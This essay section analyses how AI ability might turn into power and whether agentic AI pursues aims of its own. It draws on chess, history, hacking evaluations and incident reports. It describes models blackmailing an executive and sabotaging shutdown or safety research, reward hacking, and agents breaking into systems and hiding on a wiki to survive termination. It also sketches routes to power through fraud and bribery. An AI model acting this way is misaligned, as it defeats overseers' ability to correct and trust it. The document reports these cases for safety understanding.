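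Disease also did much to weaken both empires. Smallpox reached Tenochtitlan later in 1520 and killed a large part of the population, including the new emperor, Cuitláhuac. An epidemic, possibly also smallpox, probably killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac some years before Pizarro's victory. His sons Huáscar and Atahualpa then fought a civil war over the succession, and the war had only just ended when Pizarro arrived.

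Historians disagree about how much each cause mattered. Disease can't fully explain Atahualpa's capture, because Pizarro's men took him in a single afternoon with horses, steel weapons and a surprise attack. Pizarro also knew that Cortés had gained control by seizing a ruler, while Atahualpa knew nothing comparable about the Spaniards. Knowledge and planning mattered, but they worked because the empire was already divided.

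The famous cases also make success look more likely than it was. In 1528, Pánfilo de Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them reached Spanish Mexico. Even after Pizarro's victory, an independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

For AI, the conquests suggest that a newcomer can gain great power by helping one side in an existing conflict. The Tlaxcalans had their own reasons to work with Cortés, just as a government or company might have its own reasons to work with a dangerous AI. The AI wouldn't need to trick them if both sides expected to benefit. Unlike Atahualpa, people today have been discussing this kind of takeover for decades, but that helps only if rivals who see the danger can still refuse to use such an ally against each other.

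### Chess without a rook

Chess offers a cleaner test, because the stronger player can start with fewer pieces. Developers of the free program Leela Chess Zero have trained special versions for these "odds games". In November 2025, 19 strong players in Jerusalem played against them in slow games, with 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds per move. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports that the program won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 of the 31 games it started without a rook. It played up to 12 games at once and moved far faster than its opponents.

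Every player who beat Leela had an accuracy of at least 97%, as measured by another chess program, and some who scored above 90% still lost. Leela kept the positions so complicated that people eventually missed something and gradually lost their advantage of a rook.

The following table shows how the balance changes with the handicap and the time available. "Blitz" games give each player only a few minutes.

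| What Leela gives up | Type of game | Result or estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A knight | Slow | An even match for a strong grandmaster |
| A rook | Slow | An even match for an international master, one title below grandmaster |
| A rook | Blitz | 39 wins, 11 draws and 9 losses against grandmasters in the world's top 50 |
| A queen, in exchange for the opponent's knight | Blitz | One grandmaster beat it overall, 20 to 14 |

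Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports more than 400 games that international masters and grandmasters played against Leela at the slower blitz speed. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead. Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs these odds versions of Leela, expects their results to get noticeably worse with each extra minute their opponents get to think.

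Skill can therefore make up for a large material disadvantage, but only up to a point, which depends heavily on how much time the players have. At rook odds, Leela's performance rating was nearly 600 points higher in blitz than in the slow games, although the opponents were different. A player rated 600 points above an opponent would normally score about 97%. If this carries over to other contests, people have a much better chance against a cleverer opponent when they can slow the pace.

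Playing from behind is also a separate skill. According to *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024), one of Leela's specialised networks won 14 games, drew 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman after giving up a knight. Komodo Dragon, an older program, won only 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in its three knight-odds matches against grandmasters. A contributor to *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, a forum discussion, explains that Leela looks for the trickiest move instead of the objectively strongest one and avoids trading pieces. The contributor thinks this works very well against people but probably not against other chess programs.

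The comparison has an important limit, because people in odds games agree not to use a computer. A person with an extra rook and a strong program would almost certainly win. People facing a hostile AI could similarly use other AI systems, but how much this helps depends on whether those systems are strong enough and work for the people using them.

Chess also gives the stronger player unusual advantages. Both sides can see the whole board, the rules never change, and nobody can shut down a player for winning. The odds versions of Leela had played more than a million games by December 2025. A system trying to gain power over an uncooperative government would have no such opportunity to practise, and it might not get another chance after its first serious failure.

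### When nobody can see far ahead

Outside chess, even a very capable agent often can't predict what its actions will lead to. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives two reasons why long-range prediction is difficult. The number of possible futures grows exponentially, and small errors in a forecaster's knowledge of the present also grow.

Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions 1,000 times as accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because about ten doublings would cancel the gain in accuracy. Another 20 days would require measurements a million times as accurate as the original ones. In a system like this, huge advantages in intelligence and information bring only slightly more foresight.

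The LessWrong post on intelligence and power suggests that superintelligence may give only a small advantage in most important decisions. For example, a superintelligence might choose an action with a 48% chance of success where a person would choose one with a 45% chance. That difference would hardly matter for a single decision, such as whether to attempt a coup.

The same small advantage matters more as the number of decisions grows. After 100 separate decisions, the AI would have more successes than the person about 64% of the time. After 10,000, it would average 4,800 successes to the person's 4,500 and would almost certainly be ahead. Casinos likewise profit from a small advantage over many roulette spins, even though they can't predict any one of them.

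Kahneman and Klein regard poker and warfare as very uncertain, but good moves in both reliably improve the chance of success. Unpredictability therefore protects people best against plans that depend on a few large, unrepeatable events. It offers much less protection in finance, advertising or fraud, where a system can make thousands of small attempts and survive most of its failures.

### Breaking into computers

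Hackers can make many quick attempts and see clearly whether each one worked, so ability should turn into power faster in hacking than almost anywhere else. In April 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos Preview so good at hacking that it limited access to selected organisations, which used the model to find and fix flaws in their own software.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills an attacker needs, finding a flaw in a program and exploiting it (for example, by making the program run the attacker's instructions). Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

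The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. At 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had provided up to $100 million worth of access to its models, so the increase may have come mostly from greater effort. The maintainers of curl, an unusually well-checked program, received findings from the model that included one minor flaw and four false alarms. Other AI tools had already searched the same code. Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the new one mainly raised fewer false alarms and identified more accurately which flaws were serious.

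The British government's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out a whole cyberattack. The attack required 32 steps, from first exploring a simulated company network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to finish, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average.

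This is direct evidence that ability gives AI systems power over computers, but the test made the task easier. The testers gave the model access to the network at the start, nobody was defending the network, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The AI Security Institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company. Models have improved since then, but many organisations have also fixed flaws that the same models found.

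A break-in gives the attacker only what the computer holds or controls. Access to a bank's payment system could be worth millions, and access to a hospital's records could be used for blackmail. Taking over a general's laptop doesn't make soldiers obey unless the attacker can send orders they accept as genuine. A skilled hacker can get more power as people run more decisions through computers.

### What still takes months or years

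A digital system can make a plan in minutes but may need months to carry it out in the physical world. Moderna settled on the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genome, so designing it instantly would have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, after a trial with about 30,000 people.

The example supports Kelly's complaint about "thinkism" and fits Luuk's model, in which choosing better experiments doesn't make them shorter. Even so, 11 months was extremely fast for a vaccine, because researchers had already studied related viruses for years and governments paid for factories before they knew whether the vaccine worked. Existing knowledge and outside funding can shorten physical delays considerably.

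The delay would probably also be shorter for someone who wanted to cause harm. Much of a vaccine trial is spent showing that the vaccine is safe and works in many kinds of people. Someone making a weapon doesn't need a regulator's approval and may not care about side effects. They would still need materials, equipment and a way to test the weapon, so the need for experiments would slow harmful projects too.

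Delays give people time to notice what is happening, but only if somebody is looking. Building a factory is hard to hide, while a small laboratory might go unnoticed.

### Authority that people give away

Patel argues that power depends on authority and trust, which a clever newcomer doesn't have. But people can give a machine some authority because it is useful, without being tricked or defeated. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced personal agents called Dots. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* that each Dot has its own computer in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps and keeps working after the user leaves. It can also follow a project from ChatGPT into the workplace programs Slack and Teams.

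These agents need a lot of access to be helpful. They can use people's emails, logins and calendars (Parvez, 2026, *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). In December, OpenAI made Dots available to more of its subscribers (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

Each of these users gives a Dot only a little power, such as access to their email, and can take it back. A Dot asks for approval before sensitive actions and can't do anything its user has no authority to do, such as command an army.

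The authority that users grant to AI agents adds up to much more than any one grant suggests. If millions of agents run on the same model, one fault in the model or one decision by its developer can affect them all at once. Some users also have far more authority than others. An agent that drafts messages for a minister or manages payments for a large company can have great influence even if every action needs approval, because busy people often approve what their assistants suggest.

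Ability helps a system gain power because people delegate more to systems that do the work well, but it isn't the only factor. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that a system with fairly limited abilities can have very large effects if many people use it or if it has a critical job. A highly capable system that nobody connects to anything would have much less influence.

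Taking authority back may also become harder with time. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an organisation that still has the legal right to switch a system off but no longer has any other way to do the work. A company that has dismissed its accountants can't drop its accounting system as easily as a person can stop using a calendar assistant.

### Where the conversion is fast and where it is slow

People's protection against a very capable AI depends on what the AI has to do next. The times below are rough judgements for an AI that is much better than people at the relevant skill.

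| What the AI is trying to do | How quickly greater ability helps | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|
| Break into a poorly defended computer | Hours | Alarms, updates and disconnection |
| Make money from many small trades or frauds | Days to months | Competitors, banks and police |
| Get access that people want to give it | As soon as they agree | Users' caution and limits on permissions |
| Develop a new physical technology | Months to years | Experiments, materials and factories |
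| Win high office or lasting public trust | Usually years | Laws, rivals and people's reluctance to trust a machine |
| Foresee the result of a unique political crisis | Perhaps never | Lack of information and growing errors |
| Use a machine that needs a physical key | Not at all by thinking alone | The person who holds the key |

An AI that is powerful only on computers could still gain power elsewhere. It could use money from online fraud to pay people for physical work, order equipment under a stolen identity, or try to bribe someone who has a key. But it would depend on people at each step, and any of them might report it.

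For this reason, slow experiments and human institutions protect people best when there are also checks on digital access to them. A bank can verify who is moving money, a laboratory can check who is ordering dangerous material, and a company can require two people to approve a critical action. These checks can stop a system much cleverer than the staff, but only if the institutions don't hand the checks over to that system.

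## Do systems built as tools act on aims of their own?

If AI systems are tools, a bank that lets one approve payments has to worry about mistakes and dishonest users, but not about the system's own aims. In 2026, agents at several AI companies broke into computers that nobody had told them to access. Conitzer (2026) notes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* that people still disagree about how much responsibility lies with the AI and how much with the people who instructed it and chose its environment.

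### What would count as an aim

An AI system has an aim of its own if it steadily pursues a goal that nobody gave it, in many settings and even against instructions. This definition, like Yudkowsky and Soares's use of "wanting", describes behaviour, not feelings. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that people easily use words such as "ambition" and "resentment" when a machine plans and negotiates, and that these words can obscure the actual cause of what it does.

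A single harmful act is weak evidence that a system has aims of its own, because it usually has a more ordinary explanation. The system may have made a mistake, imitated a character from its training text, or pursued its assigned task by means its user would have forbidden. Testers can tell these explanations apart by changing the situation and seeing whether the behaviour stops.

| Explanation | What should stop the behaviour |
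|---|---|
| Error | Correct information about the situation |
| Imitation | A different story or role |
| Over-zealous completion of a task | The end of the task, or an easy permitted way to finish it |
| An aim of its own | None of these |

A system that is over-zealous in completing its assigned task can be as dangerous as one with aims of its own. Russell's coffee robot, which disables a person to finish its errand, belongs in the third row.

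METR (2026) rates real incidents by how far an agent knowingly went beyond what its user intended and by how deceptive it was. Both are useful measures of how serious an incident was, but an agent could score high on both while working entirely towards its user's goal.

### Blackmail, shutdown and sabotage

In June 2025, Anthropic published the best-known staged test, in which models from several developers managed email at a fictional company. Each model had instructions to pursue a goal. The emails revealed that the company was abandoning that goal, that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon, and that the executive was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail the executive in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

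In a simpler test that year, researchers at the nonprofit Palisade Research had OpenAI's o3 work through mathematics problems on a computer that was due to shut down before the model finished. o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the instructions told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged it in 7 of 100.

Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Claude models would sabotage AI safety research, which companies increasingly use AI to do. According to Clauday's *UK AISI Tested Whether Claude Models Sabotage Safety Research*, no Claude model sabotaged the work unprompted. When the testers started the models partway through a run that already contained some sabotage, Claude Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases and the other models in 0% to 4%.

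In the summer of 2026, Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations with models from six developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Its researchers chose situations in which a misbehaving agent could plausibly do harm and then, according to Cyber Magazine (2026), searched for "interesting failures" such as covert sabotage and help with fraud. Such a search can show that a model is capable of a behaviour, but it provides little evidence of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary work, because the researchers keep adjusting the situation until something goes wrong.

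### Were the models acting a part?

In the blackmail test, which resembles the plot of a thriller, the model reads about an affair and its own impending shutdown within a few emails, and it has few ways to respond other than blackmail. Anthropic acknowledged that this setup may have suggested blackmail to the models.

Anthropic checked whether models behaved this way because they thought the situation was fictional. It asked Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. That counts against the idea that it was only playing along with a story. But Anthropic did not control which conclusion the model reached, so something else about those runs could have caused both the conclusion and the blackmail. What a model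 writes about its situation also may not determine its behaviour.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The Decoder reports that explicit rules, such as one against using personal affairs as leverage, reduced the harmful behaviour but did not end it. Models behaved mostly safely only when they faced no threats or conflicting goals.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind reran the shutdown test because they suspected that o3 had received two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. They added a sentence saying that allowing the shutdown took priority, and the models they tested then complied every time. A system with a settled aim of staying on should not drop it because of one clearer sentence, so confusion about priorities is the better explanation for o3's behavior.

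Palisade then tested more models and more versions of the instructions. Some models, including Grok 4, still interfered with the shutdown when explicitly told not to, in up to 97% of runs for some versions, so unclear instructions can't explain every case. Models obeyed less often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, even though that part of the input normally carries the most authority. But because their behaviour depended so much on where the instruction appeared, it looks more like unreliable obedience than a steady aim.

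The sabotage result also has an ordinary explanation, because language models tend to continue whatever pattern they are given. But in most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match what it did, which is harder to dismiss. Someone monitoring only the reasoning could have missed the sabotage, whatever its cause.

### Cheating for a score

Reward hacking lies between excessive zeal and an aim of the system's own, because the model pursues a score that its developers chose but that isn't what they wanted. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026) summarizes METR's study of agents used inside four AI companies in February and March 2026. It reports that 16% of the agents' successes on hard tasks involved cheating.

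This kind of cheating is common enough to be a practical nuisance, but it doesn't extend beyond the task. The more important question is whether a model that learns to cheat also becomes worse in other ways. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested this by giving a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then training it on real programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same point in training it began to do harmful things that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

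IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* reports that further training made the model behave well in ordinary conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. The article infers that the model had learned to behave when it sensed that someone was watching. A simpler explanation is that the extra training consisted of conversations and did not carry over to other work.

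The researchers also repeated the original training after telling the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It cheated just as readily, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. Evidently that misbehaviour came less from the cheating itself than from the model's association of cheating with being a system that breaks rules. That is a form of imitation, which seems to favour the tool view, but it is reassuring only if the model stops when the context changes. A model that plays the same bad character in every task, including tasks unlike those it trained on, comes close to having an aim.

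### What agents did outside the tests

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to find the hidden answers to a benchmark on which OpenAI was testing them. They were cheating at a task they had been given, and one person quoted in Scientific American concluded, "It's not gone rogue." OpenAI's technical report on the attack similarly lists reward hacking as a common problem and says that persistence is valuable but "can amplify misalignment".

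The details make the word "tool" seem less apt. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) summarises an independent investigation which estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. In an earlier incident, agents took over a German wiki and used it to communicate. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* reports that they stored information there in case individual agents were terminated. OpenAI classed the episode as misalignment, according to Fortune (2026).

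Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post marking the book's first anniversary, stress that the agents sought resources and internet access, appointed leaders and investigated their own mortality. They add that some agents sacrificed themselves for others. These sacrifices are evidence against a simple drive for self-preservation in each agent. They fit better with agents that valued their continued operation because it helped the group finish the work, as the instrumental-goal argument predicts.

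OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the July attack and tightened its controls. On 20 September, a research model still in training gained limited internet access anyway. Kahn reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that the model was working on an information-search task, without permission to use the internet, and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped running its most capable models while it fixed the fault and tested the repair. It resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

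Asking a chatbot is an obvious way to search for information, so this looks like an assigned task pursued too zealously. It was minor compared with the July attack, but it came a month after OpenAI had announced better security. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that staff discovered an earlier escape and cleaned up the affected system, and that agents broke out again two days later without anyone noticing. If agents keep looking for ways to complete their tasks, a company can contain them only by closing every gap.

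Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during hacking tests. As Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) points out, the models were online because someone had connected them to the internet by accident, not because they had escaped. Their instructions said that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and they ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products.

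False instructions explain much of this, but perhaps not all. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents resulted from the faulty set-up "rather than evidence of misaligned goals", and later walked the letter back. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor security and two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". In a separate test, the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where the model took a series of actions that nobody had authorised. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* (2026) reports that Anthropic is most concerned about that model's recklessness.

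A case resembling the staged blackmail has also occurred in ordinary use. A volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent. The agent then published a personal attack on the volunteer to pressure them into changing their mind. In 2025, Anthropic wrote that it had seen no such behaviour in real deployments, but it now cites this case as a warning sign. As in the staged case, though, the agent was trying to finish the job it had started.

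### How often it happens

OpenAI has acknowledged dozens of incidents besides the Hugging Face attack, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. But one can't calculate the rate of incidents without also knowing how many times the agents ran.

Anthropic's first review examined 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet and found six affected runs, or about one in 23,500, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. At that rate, a company that ran a million such tests would expect about 43 break-ins. The models had been told to hack and lacked their usual safeguards, so the rate should be far lower in everyday work. The figure for these tests is also a minimum, because the review missed a group of runs that contained the fourth incident.

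Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, mostly of other kinds of work. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review, and Claude found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is fairly strong evidence that severe cases are rare at Anthropic, though it would be stronger if a model had not done the reviewing. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack also used AI to read transcripts, and found that it repeatedly left out evidence and was too confident in its conclusions.

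### Safe because they are not capable enough

The most direct evidence on whether intelligence matters comes from METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's claim that its models as of July posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) supports that claim by arguing that the models are unlikely to be very good at acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from less pervasive misalignment.

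In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

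In June, METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and concluded that the model probably could not carry out a leading research project of several weeks fully and reliably by itself. It occasionally misread complicated instructions, and on an open-ended task it focused on the wrong measures of success. The same faults would hinder a model planning a long deception.

If METR is right, people are safe from these models partly because the models are not intelligent enough to be dangerous. Greater ability would remove that protection even if the models' motives did not change. A more capable model with good aims could still be safe, so intelligence alone is not sufficient for danger. But developers can't treat the safety of today's models as evidence that the next ones will be safe, especially since METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before.

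In their review, Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and they call their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing and METR did not change its conclusions. The reviewers found that Anthropic had not done enough to rule out dangerous aims in the models, but they did not find that the models have such aims.

### Most of the time, models do as people ask

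The failures are a tiny part of what AI systems do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic safety researcher evhub (November 2025) judged most current language models to be "pretty well aligned", but was still very worried about future ones. El Louadi (2025) went further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing that nobody had observed strategic misalignment. He pointed out that models tend to flatter their users and agree with them too readily, which is nearly the opposite of pursuing a plan of their own. His claim that nobody had observed strategic misalignment was more defensible then than it is after the summer of 2026, but his observation about flattery is a good one.

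In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?*, RohanS (2026) was about 90% confident that AI systems try to do roughly what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of requests, but thinks the rare exceptions could create a more than 10% chance of existential catastrophe. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the danger comes from systems that consistently pursue large unintended goals. Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether the claim about doing what others intend would also be true of human slaves. People can obey nearly all the time without sharing their masters' aims, so obedience is weaker evidence about aims when disobedience would be punished or would fail.

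Rare failures are also hard to rule out by testing. If a model behaves well in 3,000 independent runs, its true failure rate could still be as high as about one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a company that ran it a million times a day might see 1,000 failures daily. Most would do little harm, but a single failure by a capable agent might be enough to cause serious harm. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, adds that it is hard to know whether good results on alignment tests reflect good behaviour or training that taught the models to pass such tests.

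### Where the tool view holds up

Pinker and LeCun were right that intelligence alone does not create a wish to dominate. Models that can prove famous conjectures mostly do as people ask, and in nearly every known incident the agents were still working on an assigned task. The shutdown rerun also supports LeCun's view that better instructions can prevent some of the most alarming-looking behaviour.

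The tool view is much worse at explaining how the agents pursued those tasks. OpenAI's agents took over a wiki and attacked another company, though nobody told them to and doing so violated their restrictions. Kaplan would call this a bug, but the bug was that the systems were resourceful in the wrong direction, which is dangerous whatever we call it. Anthropic's training experiment is also a problem for the tool view, because misbehaviour spread to tasks where it earned no reward.

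Nobody has yet shown an AI system pursuing the same unassigned goal for weeks, across unrelated tasks and against clear instructions, but most tests are too short to reveal such behavior. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had missed. The company paused access to the model and used the failures to design new tests.

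In a longer test, testers could give one model a series of unrelated jobs over several weeks and let it keep its memory between jobs. Each job would include a chance to gain access the job did not require, such as spare computing power or a password that would keep working afterwards. They would vary the model's role and the wording of its instructions, and would sometimes forbid it to take the extra access. If the model took the access only when that helped with the current job, excessive zeal for the job would explain the behavior. If it kept collecting access across jobs and roles despite clear prohibitions, the tool view would be wrong about that model.

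A model with a hidden aim might behave well if it recognised the test, so testers would also need to know how often they miss such aims. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An auditor working with an AI assistant identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the harmless models. But the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their aims. Reading a model's written reasoning may help to find those that do hide them. OpenAI now monitors this reasoning to learn its models' "actual goals", though Fortune (2026) notes that it does not always reflect those goals accurately. Repeating the audit over weeks of realistic work, with saboteurs trained to hide their aims, would show how far to trust an audit that finds nothing.
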